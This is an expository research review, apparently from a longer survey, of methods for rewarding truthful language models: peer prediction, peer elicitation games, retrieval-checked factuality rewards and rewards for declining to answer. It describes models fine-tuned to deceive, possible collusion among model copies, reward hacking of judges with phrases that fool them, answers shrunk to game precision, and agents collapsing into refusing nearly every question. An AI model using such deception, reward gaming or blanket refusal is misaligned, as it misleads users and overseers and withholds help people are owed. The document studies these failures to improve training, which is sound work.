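Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems, one of which extends earlier work on peer prediction to any number of agents. It assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of answers is before anyone sees their own. If they do, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score.

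The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. When everyone is honest, the average score for a pair of participants equals the mutual information between their answers, which is 0.19 nats in the example. Changing an answer by a fixed rule can't add information. Reversing yes and no preserves all of it, so a reversed equilibrium can score as well as the honest one. Leaving out details usually loses some, so the score favours informative answers as well as honest ones.

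Models trained on similar data may come close to sharing a prior, but a 135-million-parameter expert is unlikely to agree with an 8-billion-parameter participant about how answers to a physics question go together. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic. Their other theorem drops it and requires large, representative pools instead. Each agent's prior must be an independent draw from the same population of priors, and two quantities must have limits. I<sub>0</sub> limits how far one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's, and L<sub>0</sub> limits how far two agents' log probabilities for the same answer can differ. Let ε be the most that an agent may gain on average by abandoning honesty alone, and let K be (I<sub>0</sub> + L<sub>0</sub>)/ε. With |A| possible answers, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of participants and the number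 of experts are each at least

$$16K\ln\left(K+\frac{|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

If I<sub>0</sub> and L<sub>0</sub> are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the theorem's guarantee requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts for a question with four possible answers. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 standard characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The proof also mentions a version with ε² in place of ε, which would require even more. Smaller pools may well be enough in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the theorem gives no guarantee for the training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

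Independence is also hard to achieve with language models. A thousand models fine-tuned from three base models, all trained on much the same web pages, give far fewer than a thousand independent draws. Similar training can make a shared prior more plausible, but it can also make a diverse pool harder to assemble.

Both theorems consider an agent that changes its behaviour alone. If the participants are copies of the model in training, an update changes all of them together, and they could shift from honesty to a shared code without lowering any participant's score. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. Their training experiment avoided simultaneous change because it used answers collected beforehand.

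### Recovering from trained deception

For that experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, science, law and medicine, and asked for free-form answers to all of them. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Training took place in two stages:

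1. They fine-tuned an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy.
2. They sorted the participants' answers to each question by peer prediction score and paired the highest with the lowest. They then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs with DPO, using the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

The second stage recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than a baseline that built the pairs from a model's direct ratings of each answer, even when that model had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the peer prediction expert.

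This is good evidence that a very weak model can supply a useful training signal, but the task may have been unusually favourable. Three of the four participants were honest, so the lowest-scoring answer would often have come from the deceiver. The training could succeed by teaching the model to stop answering like the deceiver, without teaching it any new facts. The same training didn't seem to change accuracy much in models without the deceptive fine-tuning, such as the original Llama, which supports this reading. In the deceptive model, the training restored answers that the model had known before its deceptive fine-tuning, so the experiment was more a test of restoring honesty than of correcting false beliefs.

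### Why a weaker expert can do better

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones without training. The participants in each test were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, some instructed to be honest and others to deceive. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. The scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still distinguished them when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. A judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 did worse than chance when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size.

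The researchers suggest that a capable expert can often work out the target's answer by itself, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a great deal and a deceptive one does more damage. This widens the gap between the two sources' scores.

Factors other than size also matter, so the general trend is a poor guide to how a particular pair of models will behave. In direct comparisons between an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy scored higher on 78.5% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert, 74.1% with an expert of the same size as the participants, and only 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter expert.

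Telling honest answers from deliberate lies is also easier than telling correct answers from sincere mistakes. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the correctness of individual answers, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
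| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are always low when one of the two quantities has only two values, right and wrong. That could make the peer prediction figures smaller, but it doesn't explain why the last two are negative. With the 7B expert, higher-scoring answers were more likely to be wrong. They advise developers to try several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keep the best. This is sensible, but it means the method needs some ground truth before anyone can rely on it.

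How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across categories of questions, the average score correlated strongly with average accuracy in mathematics (0.80), biology (0.82) and physics (0.75), but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction seems to work best where answers involve structured reasoning, which is also where majority voting does well.

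### When most of the participants deceive

To test whether peer prediction merely rewards answers that resemble those of an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues used participants from different model families and, separately, equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. The advantage of weak experts persisted in both cases. It also persisted with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

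But deceptive answers can still outscore honest ones when enough of the group is deceptive. In a group of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B with a 7B expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a 360M expert, honest answers generally still scored higher, although results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Even then, a deceiver would generally have raised its own score by switching to honesty while the others kept deceiving.

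These deceivers followed the same prompt but could not coordinate. Models that learn to collude during training could be harder to catch, and Qiu and colleagues leave that problem open.

### Peer Elicitation Games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a score that needs no expert. One model writes answers, and three others mark each answer as correct or incorrect. For each pair of markers, the method splits the tasks into two halves and counts how often the pair gave each combination of marks in each half. It puts each half's four counts in a two-by-two table and calculates the determinant, which is the product of the numbers on one diagonal minus the product of those on the other. The score is the product of the two determinants.

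Suppose that in each half, two markers both say "correct" 4 times, both say "incorrect" 4 times and disagree once in each direction. Each determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, so the payment is 15 × 15 = 225. If one of them marks everything as correct, a row of each table contains only zeros, so both determinants and the payment are 0. Like Qiu and colleagues' score, the payment doesn't reward agreement that carries no information.

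If one marker reverses all its marks, though, each determinant becomes −15 and the score is still 225. Even a single marker can therefore consistently report the opposite of its actual judgements without lowering its score. Chen and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy, one that scores best whatever the others do, but their proof allows this tie. They also prove that the markers' behaviour converges to honest reporting, assuming it starts close to honesty and stays close. That starting point matters because the reversed marks earn the same score as honest ones.

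The method adjusts the probabilities of the markers' verdicts over ten rounds and takes a majority vote, without changing the models' weights. The table compares the result with the most accurate single marker before the adjustment and with the best of four other ways of combining the same models.

| Benchmark | Best single marker before | Best other vote | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
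| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are substantial. The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing among its four options would score about 25%. After the game, all three markers had nearly the same accuracy on the first three benchmarks, although two had started about 14 to 26 percentage points behind the third. Much of the benefit seems to come from raising the weaker models to the level of the strongest, which the game can do only where the models initially differ.

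Like surrogate scoring rules, the method assumes that the markers' errors are independent given the true answer. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by running the models separately, which stops them from copying each other but doesn't remove false beliefs they share from pretraining.

### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, do update the weights, with a method that differs from peer prediction in an important way. Three small models from different families answer in turn, each reading the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the group's conclusion. For every earlier answer, the method calculates r, the gain in that model's own log probability of the conclusion once it has seen its answer. It then trains the model on its own answer with a weight of

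$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{r/3}}$$

An answer that raises the log probability of the conclusion by 3 gets a weight of 0.27, while one that lowers it by 3 gets 0.73. So answers that predict the conclusion well lead to smaller updates. The rationale is that a model that already agrees with the group needs little correction. But the update makes the model's own answer more likely, so a larger update doesn't obviously push the model towards the conclusion. Some of the improvement may come from other parts of the method. Later models learn from answers they wrote after reading their peers' answers, the last model learns from the conclusion itself, and the order of the models changes in each of the five passes through the data.

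The average accuracy of the three models rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, the last column shows results for the same models fine-tuned on answers chosen by majority vote.

| Benchmark | Before | Peer-Predictive Self-Training | Majority-vote fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq | 15.6% | 18.6% | 15.6% |
| MATH-500 (whole-number answers) | 26.0% | 28.1% | 26.2% |
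| MultiArith | 64.5% | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The method did better than majority-vote fine-tuning for every model on every benchmark, and better than training each model on its own answers. Neither comparison removes only the peer-predictive weights while keeping the chain of models, so it is unclear how much those weights contribute. Feng and colleagues trained the models on the test questions, without the answers, and left performance on new questions to future work.

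They also measured how well each model could pick out correct answers among another's attempts. In most cases, the best judge of a model's answers was a different model, so diversity among models matters for practical as well as theoretical reasons. This fits earlier research they cite, which found smaller gains when the model writing answers and the model checking them are alike.

### Honest reports of shared mistakes

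In all the theorems, an honest model is one that reports its own answer. Neither the score nor the definition of equilibrium uses the true answer. Peer prediction can therefore reward a model for saying what it believes, but this makes the model truthful only where its beliefs are correct. Unlike surrogate scoring rules, peer prediction doesn't estimate how often the peer models are wrong.

If two models with different training data each have only partial knowledge of when the railway station opened, their wrong answers will probably differ, so the right year will predict the other model's answer better than any wrong year. But if both learned the same wrong date from a web page, that date will be the better predictor. The negative correlation for general knowledge suggests some caution about assuming that models' errors differ.

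A weak expert can increase the reward for repeating the misconception about knuckle cracking. Suppose it gives the arthritis answer a probability of 50% before seeing a source's answer, 90% after a source repeats the misconception and 30% after a source denies it. If every target repeats the misconception, a source that does the same earns ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, while a truthful source earns ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51. An expert with an accurate estimate of how common the misconception is would predict it confidently after either answer, so the two sources would earn nearly the same reward. The lack of knowledge that helps a weak expert detect lies may therefore also lead it to reward shared errors.

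If a question assumes that all AIs follow the same rules, a model that rejects this premise will probably score badly when its peers all list the Three Laws of Robotics. When models forecast interest rates, peer prediction can encourage them to state the probabilities they believe before the outcome is known. But if they have all learned the same mistaken theory of central banks, their honest forecasts will predict one another very well. Adding more models of the same kind won't help, because the pool needs a peer whose errors have a different origin. A retrieved document could serve as that peer only if its author didn't make the same mistake.

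## Checking claims against retrieved sources

Developers can bring in evidence from outside the models by rewarding claims that a retrieved document supports, although the document may itself be wrong. Models often make unsupported claims even when they are given the document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard for document summaries, where the latest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026.

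### From an answer to a reward

Suppose a model writes that the railway station opened in 1874 on the coastal line and closed in 1964. Most methods score such an answer in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense alone: the station opened in 1874, it was on the coastal line, and it closed in 1964.
2. A search system retrieves documents for each claim.
3. A language model, the verifier, reads each claim with its documents and judges whether they support it.
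4. A formula combines the verdicts into a reward. The simplest formula is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total.

If the documents confirm the line and the closure but not the opening date, the precision is 2/3.

This procedure began as a way to evaluate models. FActScore introduced it in 2023, usually with Wikipedia as the source. In 2024, SAFE searched the web instead, and VeriScore left out opinions and other statements that can't be checked. EAVer (2026) trains a single model to carry out the whole procedure, including grouping related claims and reusing evidence it has already found.

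Training requires checking every sampled answer, so speed matters. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. *VeriFastScore* (2025) extracts and verifies all the claims in one pass, and its scores for 12 models correlated at 0.94 with VeriScore's. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by using a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a reward model that judges truthfulness.

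### Gaming precision

A model trained on precision, the share of its claims that the sources support, can raise its reward by making fewer, safer claims. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, eight of them supported, and another makes three safe claims, all supported. The first has a precision of 0.8 and the second 1.0, although the second gives the reader fewer than half as many supported facts.

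Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add terms for detail and relevance. With F supported claims out of T, their reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu\,w$$

where w is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The table applies this formula to the two answers.

| Reward | Ten claims, eight supported | Three claims, all supported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, F/T | 0.80 | 1.00 |
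| F/(T + 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| With detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| With detail, λ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| With relevance, μ = 0.1, if w is 1 only for the longer answer | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The detail term reverses the ranking only if λ is above about 0.028. But a large λ rewards padding. When λ is 0.1, an answer with forty true but irrelevant claims earns 1.35, more than the ten-claim answer would earn even with a relevance bonus of 0.1. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

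### What each term did in training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 questions, then trained it with GRPO on another 4,000. The table gives averages over six benchmarks that call for long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
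|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make these answers less detailed, but the low win rate suggests that it made them less relevant. Adding the detail term made this worse while improving both precision and the number of supported claims, so a developer who looked only at those two measures would have chosen the least helpful model. The relevance term fixed most of the problem, and the paper's main model was trained with it but without the detail term. DPO on pairs ranked by precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only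 37.8%.

The researchers used different models as verifiers in training and testing, which reduces the risk that the gains reflect one verifier's quirks. But both verifiers follow the VeriScore procedure, and no humans checked the results.

### Rewarding the absence of contradiction

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with passages from cached web pages and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. Claims that no page mentions don't lower the reward, and an answer of "I don't know" receives 1.

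A vague answer also earns 1, so any incentive to include detail has to come from the KL penalty. Under the formula Rafailov and colleagues give for the optimum, answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. Suppose that model gives a detailed answer with an error 80% of the time, a correct detailed answer 10% of the time and a vague one 10% of the time. If training removes the erroneous answer, the other two rise to about 50% each. Vague answers become five times as common, even though training hasn't favored them over correct detailed ones.

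Training Qwen3-8B with the contradiction reward cut the average number of claims in its biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Across two benchmarks of long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. A VeriScore reward lowered that share to 40.6%, but it also reduced the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. The contradiction reward reduced that score only to 53.9.

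With the contradiction reward, the model's average score on ten tests of other abilities, including mathematics and coding, rose from 61.6 to 62.2. The researchers had a rule to stop training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, which may have helped to preserve them. Training mostly taught the model to leave out errors and added little knowledge, since its accuracy on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, rose only from 20.2% to 20.6% when it had to answer every question.

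Models can still game the reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, one model learned to give short, uninformative answers, and tripling the coefficient prevented this. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict led the model to make correct but less relevant statements.

### Results from 2026

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained several models with both the VeriScore reward and the contradiction reward. Its measure combines precision with the number of supported claims, counted up to an expected number K. If K is 10, the ten-claim answer from the earlier example scores 0.80 and the three-claim answer scores 0.46.

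On this measure, the two rewards changed Qwen3-4B's and Qwen3-8B's averages by less than one point, while Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. The small Qwen changes don't necessarily contradict Chen, Asai and colleagues' results, because a model that makes fewer false claims can gain precision while losing credit for detail. But they show that the size of the improvement depends heavily on the weight the measure gives to detail.

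Luo and colleagues had more success using retrieval to create training examples. They marked each step in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable according to how many of its claims had support, then had GPT-5 remove or soften the parts of the final answer that came from unreliable steps. These edits raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000 answers. Fine-tuning on the marked reasoning and revised answers raised Qwen3-8B's average from 65.6 to 69.1, and further training with guidance from a stronger model raised it to 70.6.

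Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured what the model leaves out. For each question, two language models listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists into a checklist. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist score (0 to 1) | Factual sentences | Win rate in creative writing |
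|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding support alone almost doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the model covered less of what the questions asked for and became worse at creative writing. It also cut the number of factual sentences from 19.4 to 8.6 with an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding only the checklist led the model to cover more points, but with less support for them.

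The combined reward weights full support at 0.5, the checklist score at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. It still favors short answers in some comparisons. If there are five required points, an answer that covers only one of them and has no unsupported sentence earns 0.56, while an answer that covers all five but has one unsupported sentence earns at most 0.50. Training nevertheless produced longer answers, possibly because every sampled answer to many questions contained an unsupported sentence, so only the checklist and relevance scores distinguished between them.

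None of these rewards helped when the model had to write biographies from memory. Almost none of the biographies were fully supported before or after training, which the researchers attribute to the model's limited knowledge of the people.

### How often verifiers are wrong

Verifiers make too many errors to be treated as ground truth. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), five language models judged 61,514 claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. Newer models probably do better, but verdicts also depend on the quality of the evidence. *VeriFastScore* reports that a search can return both supporting and contradicting passages for the same claim, which can reverse the verdict. People who reviewed 401 of its claims found high accuracy overall, but some false claims passed because the evidence was noisy.

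*Verify with Caution* (2025) found that the error in automatic measures of accuracy varies from system to system. Developers therefore can't correct a comparison between two models by subtracting the same amount from both scores.

Training can make a verifier's errors more common, because the model learns which errors earn rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge grading the answers against checklists. The weak judge agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of its decisions, and the strong one on 92%. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The strong judge's scores stayed close to the panel's, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the checklist items that the strong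 judge newly credited during training.

Even random verifier errors can favor short answers when one failed claim removes the whole reward. Suppose a verifier passes each true claim 95% of the time, independently of the others. An answer with three true claims passes with probability 0.95³, or 86%, while one with ten true claims passes 60% of the time. The expected share of claims that pass is 95% for both. This could partly explain why Chen, Asai and colleagues saw short answers with a weak KL penalty, although their verifier checks the whole answer at once and its errors may not be independent.

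Consistent errors do more damage than random ones, as Wilson and colleagues found in their experiments with majority votes. If a verifier usually accepts claims in confident, encyclopedic prose, training will make that style more common whether or not the claims are true.

### When support and truth differ

Even a perfect verifier can reward a false or misleading answer, because it checks only whether documents support the claims. The table compares a reward for supported claims with one for avoiding contradictions, assuming the verifier reads everything correctly.

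| Case | Example | Reward for support | Reward for no contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False but well documented | Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and every retrieved page repeats this | Full | Full |
| True but undocumented | The station's correct opening date, which appears only in an archive | None | Full |
| Misleading by omission | The central bank has cut its rate twice this year, with no mention of a larger rise since | Full | Full |
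| Outdated source | The interest rate is 4%, according to an article from before it changed | Full | Full, unless the search also finds a newer page |

If the retrieved pages all repeat the misconception, a truthful denial earns no reward under either rule, because the pages contradict it and none support it. The knuckle-cracking misconception may be one of the easier ones for a search to correct, because some articles debunk it. A false belief that nobody has refuted in print is harder to correct this way.

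The two rules differ on the archive date. *OpenFC* (2026), which trains a model to search for evidence and check facts, has a separate verdict for insufficient evidence and states that this verdict doesn't imply the claim is false. Rewarding any claim that the sources don't contradict follows the same principle, but it gives an invented date the same reward as the correct one if no page mentions either. Requiring support removes the reward for inventing dates, but it also removes the reward for correct claims that can't be found online.

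Checking an answer's claims one at a time can't detect an omission. A checklist like Wang, Yang and colleagues' could require the answer to mention the later rise in interest rates, but only if the models that generated the checklist had that information. An answer to the question about rules for all artificial intelligences could also pass by quoting the Three Laws of Robotics, since many pages confirm their wording. It would fail only if the verifier also treated the assumption that machines follow these laws as a claim to check.

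To handle outdated sources, the search could prefer recent pages or the verifier could compare dates. But the result would still depend on which documents the search finds. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, agreement among a Llama model's answers on Natural Questions rose from 53.2% to 68.2% when every paraphrase of a question used the same documents.

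### Scoring the sources themselves

Truthful Text Summarization, by Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, tries to remove unreliable documents before a model uses them. It applies a form of peer prediction to the sources:

1. Split the retrieved documents into two random groups.
2. Summarize each group and break the summary into claims. Each source faces only the claims from the other group, so it can't influence its own test.
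3. Have a language model record whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
4. Score every source by how often it agrees with another source about the same claim, minus how often the two agree when their positions come from different claims.
5. Discard sources with low scores and write a new summary from the rest.

The subtraction in the fourth step removes agreement that carries no information. Suppose half of the claims are true, and two sources are each right about 90% of them, with independent errors. They agree 82% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on two unrelated claims, so the score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. A source that contradicts every claim agrees with an honest one 50% of the time in both comparisons, so it scores 0.

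Jiang and colleagues tested this with questions from two datasets. For each question, a language model wrote seven sources: four accurate paraphrases of the reference answer, one correct but very brief source, one with a plausible falsehood, and one with hidden instructions to the summarizing model. The table shows how often the summary contained the correct answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
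|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Keep only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The method also gave scores near zero to four added sources that contradicted every claim, while a majority-based score rewarded them. The method costs about seven cents per question, which is expensive for a search engine.

These gains are large, but most of the sources were correct by design. The theory assumes that sources are informative on average and make independent errors, but websites often copy from one another. The score averages over many claims, so a reliable source that disagrees with one shared mistake may still be kept. However, if most sources on a topic share many false beliefs, the method could discard the accurate sources.

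Jiang and colleagues filter sources for summaries and don't train a model. Developers could use the same filter to choose the documents for a training reward, but this use would need its own test.

### A judge without sources

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) do not use retrieval in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They show a judge model the question and the answer, ask "Is the answer correct?", and use the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "yes" as the reward. The judge can be another model or the model being trained.

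On school arithmetic, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90% when trained on its own judgments of its answers, almost as quickly as with true labels. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The judge accepted wrong solutions because the model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or to repeat its final answer many times.

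Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, so the judges seem to have shared weaknesses. Giving the judge the true answer to 10% of the training questions kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the decline.

The wording of the judge's question also matters. In another experiment, the researchers gave models the true answer during training and a random answer at test time. Models rewarded for correct answers had learned to justify whatever answer they received. A model rewarded when the judge found that its solution followed logically from the problem still got over 80% of the problems right.

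Rentschler and Roberts also asked the judge whether a document supported the answer, regardless of whether the answer seemed factually correct. They added this reward to ordinary training on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. The score rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on FaithEval-Counterfactual, where the documents conflict with common knowledge and an answer counts as correct if it follows the document. Following the document is useful when a model has to summarize a contract, but the test rewards answers that are factually false.

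Without sources, a judge can check an arithmetic solution by following its steps, but if it hasn't learned when a railway station opened, its verdict on a proposed date depends on how plausible the date looks. Retrieval can supply the missing fact, or evidence against the judge's misconception. The judge can still misinterpret the sources, and a model in training may learn to exploit those mistakes.

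A verifier cannot use retrieved sources to confirm a forecast of next year's interest rate. If it requires support, it would reject even a well-calibrated forecast when no source gives the same probability. If it only checks for contradictions, it could give full reward to a forecast with a probability of 60%, the same forecast at 95%, and a refusal to forecast.

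## Rewarding a model for declining to answer

The contradiction-based reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used scores "I don't know" as high as a correct answer, while an ordinary correctness reward scores it as low as a wrong one. Giving it a score between these two might teach a model to answer when it probably knows the answer and decline when it probably doesn't.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

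In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame hallucination partly on how developers grade models. As Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarize the argument in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a model graded only right or wrong does best by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. This applies to benchmarks as well as to training rewards, so on a benchmark a model that guesses can outrank one that knows just as much but declines when unsure.

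Kalai and colleagues propose to penalize wrong answers, give less or no penalty for declining, and state the rule in the prompt. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs k and declining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)k on average, which is above 0 when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

The model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3, and 90% for k = 9. With k = 1, a guess at the railway station's opening year with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 on average, so the model should decline.

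Developers can also fix the penalty at 1 and change the reward for declining, r. The threshold is then (1 + r)/2, so a reward of 0.3 gives a threshold of 65%, and a reward of −0.25 gives 37.5%.

These rules suit questions with a definite answer better than forecasts. If the interest rate has a 60% chance of being lower next year, a model scores best by saying "lower" when k is 1 and by declining when k is 3, but neither reply tells the user the probability.

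### Results with a fixed reward

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with k = 1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents for each question. The table also shows their results with other rewards for declining.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correctness only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Declining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
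| Declining earns 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Declining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

TruthRL's model gave 3.7 points fewer correct answers than the model trained only on correctness, and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. If the two models would otherwise have given the same answers, TruthRL's model would have been right on only about one in six of the extra questions it declined. It seems to have learned which answers were guesses, not just to decline more often. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer correctly, it declined 84.5% of the time. Without the documents, it declined 45.0% of all CRAG questions.

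The effects were less predictable in smaller models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The table lists correct, wrong and declined answers, with the threshold that each reward implies.

| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Granite, 2B | Qwen, 4B |
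|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

Random guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so declining for a reward of −0.5 is no better than guessing, and neither model declined. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen answered 10.3% of questions wrongly and 48.0% correctly, compared with 32.5% and 67.5% for the untrained model without an "I don't know" option. Nearly half of the questions Qwen declined were therefore ones it could have got right, which is consistent with declining having a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 65%.

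Granite's refusal to answer when the reward for declining was 0.3 may be partly reasonable. Before training, it was right on fewer than half of the questions, and a model that can't tell which of its answers are right should then decline every question. However, when the reward for declining was 0, it answered 21% of the questions and was right on about 71% of those (15% of the total), so at 0.3 it probably declined some questions that were worth answering. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

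A model also has to decline occasionally before a reward can make it decline more. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for declining didn't change that. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for declining, it declined to answer 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

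### How declining takes over

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found a more extreme collapse in an agent that searches Wikipedia before answering. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05, so the agent should have answered whenever its chance of being right was above 5%. Instead it refused 99.9% of the questions, whereas the same training with a refusal reward of 0 produced an agent that was right 49% of the time. The researchers suggest that models are biased towards refusing because it is easier than a multi-step search.

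Once a model declines in every sample, GRPO's advantages are all zero and training stops. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with TruthRL's reward on batches of 64 questions. They blame groups of samples that contain only wrong answers and refusals. Each such group makes refusing more likely, and early in training these groups outnumber the ones that would discourage it.

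Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically why neither the reward nor the KL penalty brings the answers back. Let a be the model's probability of answering a question, and write it as a = 1/(1 + e<sup>−v</sup>), so that a higher v means more answering. If m is the average score for answering, p − (1 − p)k, training changes v in proportion to

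$$a(1-a)\left[m-\beta(v-v_0)\right]$$

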